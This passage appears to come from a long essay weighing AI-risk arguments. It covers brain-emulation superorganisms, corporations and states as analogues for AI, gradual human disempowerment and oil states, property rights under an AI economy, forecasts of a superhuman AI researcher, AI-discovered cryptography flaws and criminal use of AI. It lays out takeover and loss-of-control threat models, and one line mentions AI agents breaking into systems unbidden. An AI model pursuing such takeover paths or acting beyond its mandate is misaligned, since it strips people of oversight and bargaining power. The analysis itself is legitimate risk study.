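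He also imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who want to live would find this terrible, but a superorganism might regard the deaths as ordinary deletions. If its population could double every month, it would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months, so a threat of retaliation that deters humans might not deter it.

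In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that property rights and contracts could provide most of these economic gains. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little. He also thought shared values were hard to maintain. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn. A company that keeps resetting its workers to one saved state loses much of this knowledge. He observed that small groups have shared values much more closely than large ones throughout evolution and human history, so he saw no reason to expect a worldwide superorganism.

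Hanson is probably right about most of the economy, where a firm gains little from workers who would die for it. His reply is weaker on the use of force, because a takeover needs only an army that will follow orders, not a world-spanning superorganism. Rulers have often fallen because their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and soldiers who were all copies of one carefully tested loyalist would be much less likely to refuse.

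Shulman thought superorganisms could also help keep the peace. Rival governments could send joint teams of em inspectors into each other's territory and regularly reset them to a saved state so that, unlike human inspectors, they couldn't carry secrets home. He recommended choosing and testing the first ems carefully for benevolence, since their characters might shape everything that followed.

### Timing and computer security

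*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The 2026 estimate of computing needs illustrates this. If one em needs 20,000 chips and the world has 40 million, there can be at most 2,000 ems, even if every chip is used for emulation. If emulation arrived after computing power had grown a thousandfold, there could be two million almost at once.

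They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer. Many scans would then already exist when somebody worked out how to run them, so the first ems would be a larger group. This would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to gain a decisive lead.

The danger also depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, and destabilising for world politics if thieves could easily take it. Anyone who stole an em's file could have a skilled worker without paying for one, and anyone who seized enough computers could run an army of ems on them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research, but only if computers can be made secure. The autumn 2026 attacks by people using AI agents make that condition look harder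 to meet.

### No slot for goals

Muehlhauser and Salamon were wary of both brain emulations and AI loosely inspired by the brain. A commenter on the LessWrong reprint of Hanson's 2012 reply thought Hanson had confused the two. Either kind of system might lack a clear "slot" for desirable goals, but that would be a different problem in each case.

Engineers who build a brain-inspired AI might copy the brain's methods of learning but leave out the drives that make a baby care about faces and voices. The result would be a powerful learner with no human values and no obvious place to add them. An accurate brain emulation wouldn't need such a place, because it would start with the original person's values. The lack of one would start to matter when somebody edited the emulation to make it much smarter, because nobody would know which changes were safe.

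Emulation research could also help people build brain-inspired AI before anyone finishes an em, because both depend on learning how neurons compute. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said that emulation may help to build safe AI but is "not a stable resting point". These are reasonable grounds for caution about ems, and they don't depend on preferring biological minds to digital ones.

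The commenter's claim that ems have no value-loading problem holds only if the copy is accurate. According to the 2026 estimate, small errors in how a model learns could act like a drug. Antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, and sedatives can impair memory, though the brain's wiring stays almost the same. An em with a slightly wrong model of its own chemistry might talk sensibly for an hour but become a different person over a month. A generic em, assembled from many people's data, might have human drives but no upbringing, and someone would have to decide how to raise it.

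### Material and origin

Shulman's (2010) Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the superorganism argument to intelligent software in general. The argument applies equally to any minds that people can copy, save and delete, whether they began as humans or as code. The arguments about collapsing wages and a thousand years of politics in one calendar year also apply to both. Engineers could edit either kind of mind, but they may find an AI easier to change, for better or worse, because the human brain was not designed for editing.

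Most of the five premises of the AI case therefore hold for ems. Ems would have greater capacity through numbers and speed, arrive within our lifetimes, and not need our labour. Mistakes would be hard to correct once copies had spread, although people could go back to saved versions. Only the premise about values changes much. Accurate ems would start with human values and could diverge from them only through selection, editing and experience, whereas an AI could have inhuman goals from the start if nobody had succeeded in giving it human values.

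The opposite case, a biological mind without a human origin, also helps to separate material from origin. Suppose a laboratory bred octopuses until they were as clever as people. Nobody could predict what they would want, but they would have to hatch, grow and live in water, so people would have time to study them and decide whether to breed more.

Human origin still matters a lot. An em would know what hunger and grief are like, and some ems would probably argue for ordinary humans as Las Casas argued for the conquered peoples of the Americas. But the people who ran the em economy could choose whom to copy, and if they chose for productivity and obedience, they might never make a second copy of an em who would defend humans in this way.

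## Corporations, states and the loss of human bargaining power

A corporation is roughly an artificial agent that runs on human brains. It can own property, sue people and outlive its founders, and it can do work that would take one person thousands of years. States are older and more powerful. People have lived for centuries alongside agents that are more powerful than any individual and have somewhat different goals. These agents haven't destroyed us, so perhaps AI won't either.

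### Would the argument condemn corporations?

Katja Grace made this objection in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She took the standard argument for AI risk and replaced "AI" with "corporation", much as Hanson had replaced it with "descendant". Corporations pursue goals, because goal-directed firms make more money. Nobody knows how to give a firm exactly the goals that people have, and a firm that pursues only revenue might do well for a while before it gained enough influence to do serious harm. Powerful firms can also use their power to gain more. If the argument works, corporations should be about to take control of the future from humans, which hardly anyone believes.

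Grace thinks corporations cause problems, but that people and other organisations can keep those problems under some sort of control, and that corporations' goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad they exist. Someone might reply that corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace reasonably answers that the case for AI risk should then mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

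Corporations have sometimes been much more dangerous than they are now. The East India Company conquered a large part of India. It kept collecting land revenue through the Bengal famine of 1770, which may have killed millions of people. In the early nineteenth century its army had about 260,000 men, roughly twice as many as Britain's own. Its rule ended after many of its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857 and the British government took over its territories. The company depended on soldiers who could refuse to obey, and it answered to a stronger state.

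*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she chose the wrong organisations for her comparison. The American and Chinese governments, it notes, are far more powerful than any firm, and we should expect the largest risks to come from the most powerful organisations. This makes the comparison less comforting, because governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century through wars, massacres and famines, and several now have nuclear weapons. If we replace "AI" with "state" in the argument for AI risk, we get a conclusion that many sensible people already partly believe.

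Grace also argues that people get most of their power from the society around them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can buy drinks from across the ocean. An AI that is merely cleverer than a person would also need access to what society offers, and people could refuse to give it wages, property or legal rights. If its owners kept everything it earned, it wouldn't grow more powerful by working. This is a good reply to stories about an AI that quietly gets rich, but the owners might still become very powerful while needing hardly anyone to work for them.

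### Large models compared with markets and bureaucracies

Some researchers think it is a mistake even to call today's AI an agent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. It leaves out nearly everything, but people can act on it. A language model similarly compresses a huge body of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application draws indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

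A paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, treats markets, bureaucracies and machines as one family of artificial intelligences. All three reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and look for patterns in them.

On this view, we can learn about AI from the harm done by older systems. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks came to manage the financial economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability that led to the 2008 crisis was building. People have also learned to limit such harm, though only through long and deliberate effort, with measures such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

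Two of the four authors, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, restated the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They think that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life beyond recognition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is another stage of it. In an earlier essay for *The Economist*, quoted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, they wrote that we have "lived among shoggoths for centuries", comparing markets and bureaucracies to the artificial servants that rebel against their makers in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

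This supports Hanson's view that the danger is general, since a market can ruin a town without anyone wishing it harm. But Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI systems could be real agents, and they set this possibility aside mainly because such systems seemed very far away in early 2025. Companies now use large models to plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the comparison with a library catalogue fits much less well than it did.

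Another difference holds even if the models have no goals of their own. Shalizi writes in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". A bureaucracy, for example, needs clerks. A large model that can do a clerk's job is a social technology that lets these older ones run with fewer people.

### Human speed and human parts

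Grace asked what protects us from corporations but wouldn't protect us from AI. One good answer, from Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, is that companies have little advantage over individuals at tasks people can't divide among themselves. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a team made up of the rest of the world. Large companies are far better than individuals at work that splits into many parts, such as designing an airliner, but corporate strategy seems to be more like Go, since an employee can often see a better plan than the company's.

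In his AI safety video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, Robert Miles estimates how much a team gains by asking everyone for an idea and keeping the best. If one person's ideas have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best idea will average about 150 with 100 people, 165 with 1,000, and 228 with all eight billion people on Earth. Miles reports smaller gains, to around 125 with 100 people and 135 with 1,000, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. On either set of figures, a company that hires ten times as many people gets only slightly better ideas, and it never gets one that no human could have had.

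The managers also have to recognise the best idea when they hear it. When the program AlphaGo played move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator took it for a mistake, but it more or less won AlphaGo the game. A company of Go players would probably have rejected the move.

Hiring more people helps a company do more work, but not react faster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* observes that no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute. Miles compares a company to a disk sent through the post, which delivers a vast amount of data but takes several days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies.

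A company can't copy its best employee, whereas an AI could run more copies of itself whenever it got more computing power. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that people can't separate their software from their hardware. Physical barriers that confine people may therefore do little to contain a program that can move between computers.

The most important protection is probably that companies consist of people with lives of their own. Tobacco companies have done enormous harm, but their directors wouldn't agree to a plan that killed everyone, because they would die too. Arbital also points out that an executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison, while other people got much of the benefit. And every company has to deal with governments, competitors and customers who are about as clever as its own staff and think at the same speed.

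All of these protections come from the people inside and around a corporation. If AI systems replaced its managers, engineers and guards, the corporation could lose most of those protections even though its name, charter and shareholders stayed the same.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to society as a whole. It describes how people could gradually lose their influence, without a sudden takeover, because institutions stop needing their work and consent. This could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

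Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems can't run without people. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could.

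For more than a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because you have earned money by doing something useful for someone else. If AI did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

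Competition would push companies in this direction even if their managers disliked it. An AI worker doesn't sleep or need years of training, and its employer pays no minimum wage or social security contributions. As people came to expect automation, fewer would train for the jobs it threatened, leaving employers fewer skilled humans to hire. Wages might give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

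Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships that invested in education, and they became democracies about two generations later. Even a brutal ruler depends on police who could change sides. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems ran surveillance and weapons, a government could ignore its people at much less risk.

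Customs and beliefs also depend on people, so an ideology that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with it, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could create and pass on culture among themselves, an ideology could spread without human followers, and this limit would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a cultural pattern that AI systems help to preserve. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

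The three systems can also make one another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would replace the lost wages, but people would depend for nearly everything on a government that hardly depended on them. AI companies could also spend some of their profits to get the laws they want.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms. Having lost most of their influence over the government, they might be unable to change this.

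The argument is weakest where it moves from dependence on AI to permanent loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who hand decisions to AI may still keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. For the loss to be permanent, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that people would lose these as well. They rely mostly on the plausible but uncertain claims that whoever holds back will lose out to competitors and that AI could help a government prevent a revolt.

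### Which steps depend on AI

Much of this argument would apply to any large change. Workers had bargaining power long before computers. After the Black Death killed perhaps half of England's people, the surviving labourers got higher wages despite a law against raising them, because landowners couldn't bring in the harvest without them. Even the Spanish conquerors had a reason to keep conquered people alive, because they needed workers. Rich groups have long bought political influence. The spread of farming shows that competition can establish a way of life that few people would have chosen.

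No earlier technology, however, could replace people in nearly every role at once. The calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate. An AI that could also make that decision, and could work as an official or a soldier, would remove corporations' and states' need for human work, which had given ordinary people their bargaining power.

Cheap brain emulations would also weaken human bargaining power, so the danger requires only workers that are cheap to copy, not machines with strange values. Giving AI systems the values we intend would not be enough to prevent it. Garfinkel's observation that nobody has ever controlled history doesn't remove the problem. Medieval peasants had no say over the distant future, but they had some bargaining power because their lords needed their labor.

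### States that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from oil and have little need to tax their people. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government can become more independent of its citizens. People who pay no tax may take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep soldiers and rich families loyal.

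The political scientist Michael Ross found evidence for this when he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that exported more oil tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. The Gulf monarchies fit the pattern well. Kuwait had an unusually strong elected parliament for the region, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years.

The comparison between countries may be misleading, though, because oil states differ in many other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that becoming more dependent on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Equatorial Guinea had a murderous dictatorship well before its oil boom in the 1990s. In later work, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen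 argued that oil began to hold back democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who receives the money, and the same would be true of the profits from AI.

The Gulf states also complicate the idea that people do well because others need them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up the great majority of residents and do most of the work, yet they have few rights. Citizens, whose labour matters much less, get free healthcare, subsidies and well-paid government jobs. An employer can replace any one foreign worker, and the government can deport those who protest. Being needed as a group gives people little power if they can't act together. Rulers may also be generous to citizens because they share a religion, a language and often family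 ties. Those ties could keep human rulers generous even if AI did all the work.

But no oil state has been able to do entirely without people. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the shah's oil exports. The following February, the army declared itself neutral, and what was left of the shah's government fell. If machines had run the oilfields and the army, there could have been no strike and no declaration of neutrality. Bahrain's monarchy, which has long recruited police from abroad, survived an uprising in 2011 with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. The foreign police and troops had fewer ties to the protesters than local recruits would have had, and an AI system might have none.

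Oil states are fairly good evidence that a government can ignore voters if it doesn't need taxpayers. But several of them look after their citizens very well, so they are poor evidence that such a government would let its people starve. Oil states also still need soldiers, so they don't show what a government would do if it didn't.

### Whether people would resist

The most detailed criticism of this scenario comes from the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways for the loss of influence to reinforce itself and almost none for people to slow it down. They imagine a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance, which he thinks is unlikely because people have often organised against the effects of new technology. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811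 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI.

He expects resistance to AI to grow, and notes that many people whose jobs are at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. Others will depend on AI companies for their living or grow attached to AI companions, and he can imagine them forming a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists". Because countries will also differ, a single smooth decline across the whole world would be surprising. The European Union may cushion the loss of jobs better than the United States, and the Chinese government can control both the technology and what people say about it.

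Jedlička's most original point is that people may react to superhuman AI before it arrives. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to fail. In the same way, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause strikes, new laws or even revolutions. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their reactions might prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

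He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict and that the path would probably be uneven. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, but they answer mainly that economic power can shape politics and culture. That is a reason to expect a hard fight, but it doesn't show who would win.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than he suggests. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The screenwriters did better because studios still needed scripts. A strike works by withholding labour, so it fails once nobody wants that labour. Jedlička acknowledges that governments may suppress revolts and come out stronger, that warnings may go unheeded, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest. His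 argument makes disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would come in time.

His point about expectations is valuable because people who act early still have work to withhold, taxes to refuse and relatives in the army. Kulveit and colleagues suggest demands these people could make, including limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But a country that adopted such limits alone might fall behind its rivals, so resistance in one place may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

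### Property without power

Hanson expects people who lose their wages to live off property that grows about as fast as the economy. Even then, their share of the economy could shrink.

Suppose people spend a tenth of the return on their property and reinvest the rest, while AI-run businesses reinvest everything. By the time the economy has doubled ten times, it is 1,024 times as large, and human property has grown by a factor of

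2^(0.9 × 10) = 2⁹ = 512.

Every owner is far richer, but the human share of all wealth has halved. After 100 doublings, or a little over eight years at one doubling a month, that share would be about a thousandth of its starting value.

Whether this matters depends on prices. Manufactured goods might become almost free. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, then after the first ten doublings 512 times as much money would buy half as much land, and the amount would keep falling. Hanson's retired humans could have very large bank balances and still find it hard to keep their farms. Many people also have nothing to invest. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, so most of them would need help before their wages disappeared.

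The larger problem is whether people could keep what they owned. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would hold once AIs had most of the hard power, meaning the ability to make others comply by force. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example also partly supports Hanson, because many aristocratic families kept large estates long after they had stopped running the country.

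The old families were lucky that the factory owners who succeeded them also had property to protect, lived under the same law, and often married their daughters into those families. Hanson hopes for something similar with AIs, which would need secure property to trade with one another and might hesitate to set a precedent by robbing humans.

The Cherokee had good reason to expect this kind of protection. They had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But Georgia wanted the land, and in 1838 the army began to drive about 16,000 Cherokee west. Perhaps 4,000 died. White landowners in Georgia kept secure titles throughout, so robbing the Cherokee didn't make property unsafe for everyone else. It would be at least as easy to distinguish humans from AIs as it was to distinguish the Cherokee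 from white landowners.

Economic usefulness doesn't always protect people either. Ugandan Asians ran much of their country's trade in 1972, when the dictator Idi Amin gave most of them 90 days to leave and seized their businesses. The economy suffered badly, and a later government returned thousands of properties, largely to revive it. But most of those returns came only in the early 1990s, about 20 years after the expulsion.

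Many weak people and small states do keep their property. Pensioners are safe in most rich countries, and Luxembourg's larger neighbours don't seize its banks. They are safe because stronger people care about them or have their own reasons to uphold the rules. Human owners in an AI economy would need whoever controlled the police and the weapons to have similar motives. If a human government had that control, the owners would have to trust it without being able to strike or revolt. If AIs had it, the owners' safety would depend on the AIs' goals.

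## AI since 2023 as a fast-spreading technology

In 2026 people still run the companies, the police and the armies. If Hanson is right that fast change is dangerous whatever causes it, AI should already be doing some harm just by changing things faster than people can adjust. That harm should be visible without any assumptions about AI systems' goals.

### Why the effects might take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for treating AI as one more technology. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor.

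They divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion follows as use spreads and organisations rearrange their work. A laboratory can make a sudden breakthrough, but the later stages have their own limits on speed.

Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, it had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The gains came once they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

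Progress is also slower where mistakes can do harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and gathering data, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. Organisations also know a great deal that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit how much anyone can speed these up.

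Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept to this view. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argued that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. But they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in a July conference talk called *What will be left for us to work on?*, made the same concession about self-improvement but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

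In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still doubted that AI could do open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

### A forecast for 2027

On the same day, 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a much more dramatic forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

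Their main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is what you get by counting the acceleration in doublings:

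2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

At that speed, a year's worth of progress takes about seven months.

They then projected this forward in several ways to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A simple extension of recent progress in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Projecting from reports of how much AI speeds up staff gives mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

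These dates agree fairly well, but nearly all of them depend on evidence from one company. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, was about to sell shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. The forecasters' own record is another reason for caution. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

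Others have changed their minds as quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade, then three months later expecting it by 2030. Patel relies partly on the same METR report, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if Lifland and colleagues are right about the laboratories. A company might have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most hospitals and law firms still worked much as they had in 2025. The main disagreement is about what would happen next. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that slow diffusion "merely" buys time, because new companies built around AI could either help slow firms adopt it or put them out of business. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in believing this,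 but his argument exposes a weakness in the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to work out the new layouts themselves, whereas AI better than any expert could help firms reorganise. It would be less able to shorten a drug trial or get a law through parliament.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Among measures of AI, those of ability are rising fastest. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of attempts. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days. At the earlier rate it would grow about threefold in a year, and at the 2025 rate more than sixfold. Electricity has no close equivalent to this measure. Setting it beside the spread of electric motors would compare an invention's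 improvement with an economy's use of one.

AI also appears to have spread fast when measured by number of users. About 40% of American adults had tried generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. The internet also spread more slowly. In Pew Research Center surveys, about 14% of American adults were online in 1995 and about half in 2000. But computers were expensive, while a chatbot can be free. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In 2025 they noted that, nearly a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

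Those figures are already old, and even by the low estimate of working hours, AI has not spread slowly by historical standards. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's power station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. They reached half about 20 years later. The measures differ, since a motor ran a machine all day, while an hour of AI-assisted work might include only one question to a chatbot.

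Revenue is stronger evidence, because it shows what customers will pay for. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its run rate, the revenue it would take in over a year at its current pace, had risen from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August. Google took two years to grow from about $1.5 billion in annual revenue in 2003 to about $6 billion in 2005. Still, a firm can buy a lot of AI before it learns to work differently, as factory owners did with electric motors.

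The historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a history conference in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). This fits what is known about adoption in offices and hospitals. One change, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, is that a new AI ability can reach everyone on the day of its release, whereas people came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections got faster.

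The obstacles to adopting AI don't slow everyone equally. A hospital needs reliable software, trained staff and legal approval. A thief needs none of these and loses little by failing repeatedly, so harmful uses of AI may spread faster than useful ones.

### Old flaws in the internet's locks

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and its rival OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

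The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so fast progress didn't create them. A human mathematician could have found them too, with much the same consequences. AI led people to find them sooner and may leave everyone else less time to respond. Researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a function widely used in digital signatures, in 2005, but nobody publicly demonstrated it in practice until 12 years later. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own vulnerable systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

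Cryptographers have a simple rule for judging such delays, which the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed for quantum computers. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

For example, if medical records must stay secret for ten years and replacing their encryption takes five, the records are safe only if the attack is at least 15 years away. If AI brings the attack forward to six years from now, even replacing the encryption tomorrow won't protect records that someone has already copied. No outsider knows *z*, the time until such an attack, for the new weaknesses, or whether they would allow one.

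Familiar remedies have mostly worked so far. Researchers have long reported flaws privately so that others can fix them before criminals find out. A replacement was also ready, because the US standards agency, NIST, had been developing encryption to resist future quantum computers since 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The new standards rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. But having a replacement ready was partly luck. If AI had found the same flaws ten years earlier, engineers would have had to design and test one in a hurry.

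Secrecy also makes it hard for other organisations to know how fast to move. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, separately described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse was coming soon. A large bank can afford to hurry anyway, but a town council or a maker of cheap medical devices may wait, and some old equipment can't run new encryption.

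Nobody has reported a theft that used these flaws. The harm so far is the expense of a rushed replacement and the chance of mistakes in it, both of which come from speed. The companies also warn that there are laboratories outside the United States, so somebody less careful could find the same flaws before the replacement is complete.

### Cheaper attacks

Criminals using AI have done more direct damage. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

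In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving methods attackers already used. It also expected AI to make attacks easier for beginners.

Cost probably matters at least as much as speed here. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth making only when the attacker expects to gain more than *c*/*p* from a success. At $50 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, a victim has to be worth more than $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the victim only has to be worth more than $100. A dentist's office that was never worth attacking can then become a target, even if its software and the attacker's methods stay the same.

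Organisations that are slow to install software updates are easier to attack. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, a program called WannaCry used the flaw to disrupt at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, many of which hadn't installed the fix. If AI lets attackers exploit a published flaw within days, organisations that take months to update will be exposed to many more attacks of this kind.

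Patches, backups and two-step logins still work when people use them, but many people don't. These measures protect a well-run company about as well as before, but do less for a small one with no security staff. AI can also help, by finding flaws before attackers do or by installing updates automatically. But withdrawing a dangerous model isn't a dependable remedy, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it.

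This supports Hanson's claim that much of the danger from AI is general, because people started these attacks for money. AI agents that break into systems nobody told them to attack are a separate problem.

### Call centres

Call centres are an obvious place to look for lost jobs, since chatbots can answer routine questions. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

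Job losses in call centres can be hard to see. A quarter or more of the staff often leave every year anyway, so an employer could shrink a good deal without dismissing anybody. AI may not be responsible for every lost job, since customers have also been moving to websites and apps.

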